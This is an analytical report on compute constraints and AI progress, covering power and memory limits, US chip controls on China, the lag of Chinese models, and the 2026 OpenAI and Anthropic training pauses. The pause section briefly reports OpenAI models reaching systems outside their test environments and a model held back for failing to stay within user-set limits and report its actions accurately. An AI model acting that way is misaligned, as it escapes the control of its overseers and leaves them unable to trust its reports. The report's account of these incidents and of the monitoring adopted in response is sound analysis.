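Texas suspended at least some approvals for about three and a half months. If the pause had caused an equally long delay to every new data centre in the world, while compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have had about 23 per cent less compute on any given date. The actual loss must be far smaller, because the pause affected one state and developers can build elsewhere. Only a lasting or widespread halt would change the growth rate.

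### Whether there is one binding constraint

Analysts have called each of these limits "the binding constraint" in turn. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on 2030 training runs. Packaging held back chip production later that year, and memory held it back in 2025. According to *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026), research firms at an industry forum in October 2026 added construction speed, immature technology and funding to the list.

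Some of these statements are compatible because they concern different dates. Others differ because shortages vary by place. For example, memory can limit how many chips Nvidia sells worldwide while a missing pipeline keeps one site in New Mexico from opening.

The amount of compute gained by removing the tightest limit also depends on how close the other limits are. Suppose memory makers can supply 10 million AI chips a year, TSMC can package 11 million, and data centres have power for 12 million. Memory is the tightest limit, but doubling its supply would add only 1 million chips, because packaging would then be the limit. Doubling both memory and packaging would add 2 million. To double the number of chips in use, all three industries would have to expand.

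At least one input was in short supply throughout 2024 and 2025, yet new computing power grew about 2.5-fold a year. Shortages probably kept it from growing faster, but they also raised suppliers' profits and gave them a reason to expand.

How long a limit lasts depends on what can relax it.

| Limit | How companies can relax it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Outbid makers of phone and computer chips | Months |
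| Packaging | Expand TSMC's lines or use another supplier | About a year, going by 2025 |
| Memory | Convert ordinary memory lines, then build new ones | Two years or more, if the shortage lasts through 2027 |
| Power plants | Build gas or solar plants | Under 2 years, if turbines and permits are available |
| Connecting power plants to the grid | Wait, or generate power on site | About 5 years |
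| Transmission lines | Build new ones, or build data centres elsewhere | About 10 years |

Higher prices increase the supply available for AI fastest when AI companies can outbid buyers in other industries, as they can for logic dies. AI already uses almost all HBM, so until new production lines open, a higher price mostly determines which AI company gets the chips.

A developer short of power at one site can also spread a training run over several. EPRI reports that developers have synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. Much greater distances look feasible in theory. In the 2024 study's example, data centres across the US share an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and each model update takes at least 110 milliseconds to go around it twice. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The links would have to carry enormous amounts of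 data, but Epoch AI expected them to cost little compared with the chips.

Better software also makes the supply of compute go further. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute provided nearly 1.8 times as much agent capacity as a year before.

Over a few months, the supply of compute is almost fixed, so a shortage is a hard limit. Over two or three years, supply depends largely on what companies ordered and what governments allowed. Economists find a similar pattern with labour and capital.

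The limits could still tighten at the same time. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, cited in The Week, warns that companies might end up with more chips than they have places to run them, partly because first-time developers are behind almost half of the planned US capacity. Power and construction would then limit compute, and extra memory would not help.

### From available compute to capability

A supply study estimates how much compute could exist. To predict what developers would achieve with it, an analyst also needs a theory of how compute turns into capability, and the evidence for that theory comes from other research.

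In the 2024 study, Epoch AI thought that progress by 2030 might be as dramatic as the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would exceed GPT-4's training compute by as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. But developers also found better methods and data between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so the comparison holds only if methods keep improving as well.

*AI in 2030* states the assumption more explicitly. It treats compute as the key to AI progress and new algorithms as important mainly because they let developers use more of it. On that basis, it extends trends on benchmarks where larger models already do better, and presents the results as a minimum for future AI capabilities. It acknowledges that capabilities could rise faster than predicted if compute isn't a bottleneck.

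The method can't predict when AI will learn to do tasks on which it has shown no progress. *AI in 2030* gives the example of reasoning models. Researchers already knew that models could do better by using more compute on each answer, but reinforcement learning suddenly made this far more effective. Nobody could have predicted the size of that gain from a forecast of chip production.

The 2024 study's highest estimate of the training compute that electricity supply would allow is a hundred times its lowest. By the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use, that difference is worth about 30 points on the ECI, or two years of progress at 15 points a year. Predictions of capability would therefore vary widely even if the conversion from compute to capability were known exactly.

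## What happened when compute was restricted or left unused

Two kinds of event give some evidence of what happens when developers have less compute or use less of it. US export controls have limited China's access to AI chips since 2022, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training even though they had the chips for it. Neither isolates the effect of compute, because both also changed other things.

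### The US chip rules

The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which it could sell in China until the US banned it in October 2023. DeepSeek reported that it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for its reasoning model R1. After the ban, the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies could legally import was the much weaker H20.

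In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 and calculates about as fast. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the H200 as fully capable of training modern large models. Under the final rule of 15 January 2026, Nvidia could sell China at most half as many H200s as it sold to US customers for domestic use. Each chip had to pass through the US for testing and was subject to a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

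Few of the permitted chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. The US approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government restricted imports because it wanted companies to use domestic processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong had almost as much computing power as all of xAI's chips at the end of 2025. Each company's 10,000 had less than 1 per cent of the computing power of OpenAI's chips at that time.

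On 16 November 2026 the US issued an interim rule against a different route, remote access to chips in other countries. The rule limits chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day later Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. Sales of these chips to China brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

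### Chips from other sources

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that Chinese developers had been renting compute in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Some of that compute came from chips they could not import. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says leading Chinese laboratories gained access to Blackwell chips abroad.

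The rented capacity may have been much larger than the legal imports. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year. At the latest quarterly rate, direct sales of H200s and related chips would have been under $10 billion a year. The forecast may include data centres that also serve customers outside China, so the comparison is rough.

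Other chips may have entered China illegally. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the parameters of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Such patterns can identify the type of chip but not its location, so they can't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad. Chinese developers could also buy domestic processors, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, although these were slower than Nvidia's best.

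No public yearly total covers all these sources, so it is unclear how much compute the controls took away from Chinese developers, or whether their compute grew more slowly than US developers' did.

### How far Chinese models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because many leading Chinese developers release their models this way. A model's lag is the time since a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, first performed as well. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

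The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on 70 cybersecurity tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

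AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks without human help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it tested the models on few networks, and warns against applying either result to other abilities.

| Test | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
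| ECI | Estimate published in October 2025 | About 3 months |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |

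The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The cyber estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap narrowed and then widened again.

Leading models often improve in jumps, so a follower can match one model soon after its release and still be far behind the next. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another combined index, matching a version of GPT-5 released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had reached 60 by then.

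Public benchmarks may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service could lower the models' scores.

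In one case, the gap between Chinese and US models remained large. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested how well Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could exploit software flaws. It did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than leading US models.

### Similar scores from less training compute

Epoch AI's data allow a more direct comparison, because they include training compute as well as ECI scores for some models.

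| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
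| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the training compute. Training compute usually grows fourfold a year, so an eightfold difference equals 18 months of growth. If each developer's capability simply followed its own training compute, R1 should have been about that far behind. This is good evidence against the fixed-path claim as applied to individual developers' training compute.

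It also suggests that the leading models performed well below what their compute allowed. DeepSeek could hardly have matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet so soon with so much less compute if Anthropic had already got nearly everything possible out of that model's training run.

Chinese models kept improving even though their training runs grew little. Between the updated R1 and Kimi K2.5, training compute rose by 45 per cent and the score rose by 6 points. Using the elasticity from Cunningham and colleagues, the extra compute accounts for about 2.4 of those points. If the 6-point gain is accurate, the rest must come from better methods, better data and copying from other models, but the gain is smaller than the uncertainty range for either model's score.

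### Learning from the leaders

The training compute figures in the table do not account for what Chinese developers learned from models others had already trained. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after o1-preview showed that reasoning models worked, but it did not fully catch up.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws. One possible reason is that US models refuse many requests for such attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about them.

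A lag can also have causes unrelated to chips. Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 with its open-weight Llama 3 405B, although it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. DeepSeek later came much closer to the leading reasoning models while under export controls.

These complications bias the evidence in different directions. Overseas rental and smuggling may have left companies with compute that the controls were meant to remove, which would make losing compute look less harmful to progress than it is. Learning from US models hides the effect of any compute the controls did remove. The Chinese government's import limits make the controls look more effective than they were, because companies also lost chips that the US would have let them buy.

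The controls also weren't a proper intervention, because they weren't independent of progress in China. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials apparently came to believe that selling the H200 could slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

The shortage may also have led Chinese developers to look for methods that save compute, as the idea of directed technical change predicts. If so, an analyst who assumes they would have found these methods anyway will overestimate the harm from losing chips.

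### What a follower's lag shows about the pace

A steady lag means that the follower is improving as fast as the leader, however far behind it is. Suppose capability rises steadily at the speed v_leader for the leader and v_follower for the follower. The lag then changes at the rate

change in lag = 1 − v_follower / v_leader

A follower that improves at half the leader's speed falls another six months behind every year.

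If Chinese compute had grown half as fast as American compute since 2022 and progress were strictly proportional to compute growth, the lag would have grown by about two years over four years. The measured lags are much shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the lag's increase from three to four months on the ECI as slight, and on AISI's tests the lag shrank.

Supporters of the compute view can reasonably reply that Chinese compute may have grown about as fast as American compute from a lower base. If capability rises in proportion to compute, Chinese capability would then be lower but rise at the same speed, which is what happened. Without reliable figures for the growth of Chinese compute, the steady lag is not enough to tell whether this explanation is right or the followers' compute hardly matters.

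The evidence is even less informative about what sets the pace at the frontier. If a follower gets most of its methods from the leader and has enough compute to copy them, its speed depends on the leader's speed, whether the leader's progress came from chips, ideas or money. As with other catch-up progress, repeating an advance cheaply doesn't show that the advance would have happened without the larger training runs.

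The November 2026 rule could provide a better test if the US enforces it. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that it "sets everyone back in China". Suppose the rule halves the growth rate of Chinese compute while US growth continues unchanged. If progress is strictly proportional to compute growth, China's lag will grow by six months a year. Ho and colleagues' growth-accounting figures imply that halving compute growth slows the growth of effective compute by 29 per cent, in which case the lag would grow by about three and a half months a year. Either change should be visible after two years, but not after a few months, because current estimates of the lag differ by several months.

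The test would still need figures on smuggling, domestic chips and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If China let the H200s in, they could offset part of the rule's effect.

### The pauses of 2026

The developers who paused in 2026 already had their chips. OpenAI slowed training after security incidents in which its models reached systems outside their test environments, and after signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

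| Date in 2026 | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| July | Stops running its leading models in research clusters on tasks that involve running code or using tools with internet access, then begins restoring the work in stages |
| August | Pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and keeps its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Discovers another incident and pauses training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models |
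| Late September | Cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumes training and internal use, with no internet access during training |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The August pause covered only reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test safeguards for the large run. But other work stopped for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and says a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, pending more secure systems.

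The September pause was broader but lasted only 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI kept releasing products. It introduced a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, two days before the pause ended, and another, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within the limits users set and at telling them what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A lack of compute was not the reason. Customers did not get the model, but OpenAI could still learn from it, so a measure of progress based on public releases would show a delay even if the company's research had not slowed.

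Anthropic also slowed some of its training. On 31 August it announced that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

Each company left only part of its compute unused. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it restored workloads. It also used a great deal of compute on AI agents that searched its systems for weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It had the same chips as before but devoted fewer of them to making models more capable.

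### Whether the pauses affected capability

No published measurement isolates the effect of the pauses, and OpenAI's releases since then show no sign of a large effect. In September, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be OpenAI's last major model for a while. A better version appeared about 11 weeks later. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had been a little under two months.

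OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new version scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work, both at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own results, and it chose which tests to announce. They show that the model improved, but not whether it would have improved more without the pauses. OpenAI also hasn't said how much of the model's training happened before September.

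The two main pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all progress had stopped for that time, the effect would be hard to detect. The best ECI score was rising by 19 points a year, so it would have been 1.3 points lower as a result, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 is about 10 points wide.

METR measured faster progress at Anthropic in the year to October 2026, which included the pause. If that progress was 29 points a year and stopped completely for four weeks, Anthropic would have lost about 2 points. METR's range for the acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, is much too wide for a loss that small to be detectable. The result makes a severe slowdown from the pause unlikely, but METR could have missed a moderate one.

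Over time, some of the new safeguards may take up more compute than the pauses left unused. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring systems add roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute used by the work they monitor. Under a fixed compute budget, that would leave about 17 per cent less for the monitored work. OpenAI's total compute is tripling each year, so growth would make up for this in two months.

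Training without internet access could also make models learn less well. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models now practise on stored copies of web pages, and will do so until better safeguards justify wider access. OpenAI says training does not need the live internet, but there is no independent evidence yet on whether models learn equally well without it.

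### What the pauses test

The pauses confirm that having chips isn't enough to produce progress, since a developer can do far less capability research than its compute allows. This fits the view that compute only bounds progress. It is also compatible with the fixed-path claim, which allows capability to differ by up to six months from the path that compute predicts. A 25-day delay is well within that margin.

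These episodes are a poor test of whether progress is proportional to compute, because compute wasn't the only input that changed. OpenAI's staff had to spend time on security, which left less time for research. The September pause also stopped internal use of the company's best models, some of which could have been helping researchers. Any of these changes could have caused a slowdown.

OpenAI may still have useful evidence from those 11 days. It could compare teams that relied heavily on its best models with teams that did not, and publish how many experiments each completed before, during and after the pause. The teams wouldn't have been randomly assigned, but the comparison could still show how much a sudden loss of AI assistance slows research.

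People who think compute sets the pace can reply that short pauses by individual companies shift the timing of progress without changing its trend, because research plans survive a pause, chips keep arriving, and competitors keep discovering methods that the paused company can learn from. The 2026 record fits this reply, but it would also fit the view that methods set the pace, because researchers retain their knowledge through a 25-day pause. It is also unclear whether the Texas halt on data centre permits changes the trend in supply or only its timing.

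A longer pause would better distinguish the two views. Suppose a developer stopped all capability research for two years while its compute kept tripling annually. At 15 ECI points a year, it would miss 30 points of progress. It would resume with nine times the compute, which would add about 14 points with its old methods, based on the elasticity from Cunningham and colleagues.

The remaining 16 points equal about a year of progress. If the fixed-path claim is correct, the developer should soon recover most of them, because its larger supply of compute would let it find the missing methods quickly. If methods depend mainly on years of research, the delay should last. Gan's models of deliberate pacing also let compute accumulate during a pause, but they assume how capability responds to the added compute, whereas this test would measure it.

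A pause would be useful evidence about compute's role in AI progress only if all the leading developers took part. A company that paused alone could recover quickly by copying its competitors' methods, just as Chinese developers have learned from US models.

A joint pause by the US leaders could also show how much the followers depend on them. If Chinese developers continued at their present speed, they would reach the leaders' last models within several months. If their progress then slowed sharply, that would suggest they had relied on advances made elsewhere. If they moved past those models at the same speed with their restricted supply of chips, the US developers' larger chip stocks would look much less important to the pace of progress.
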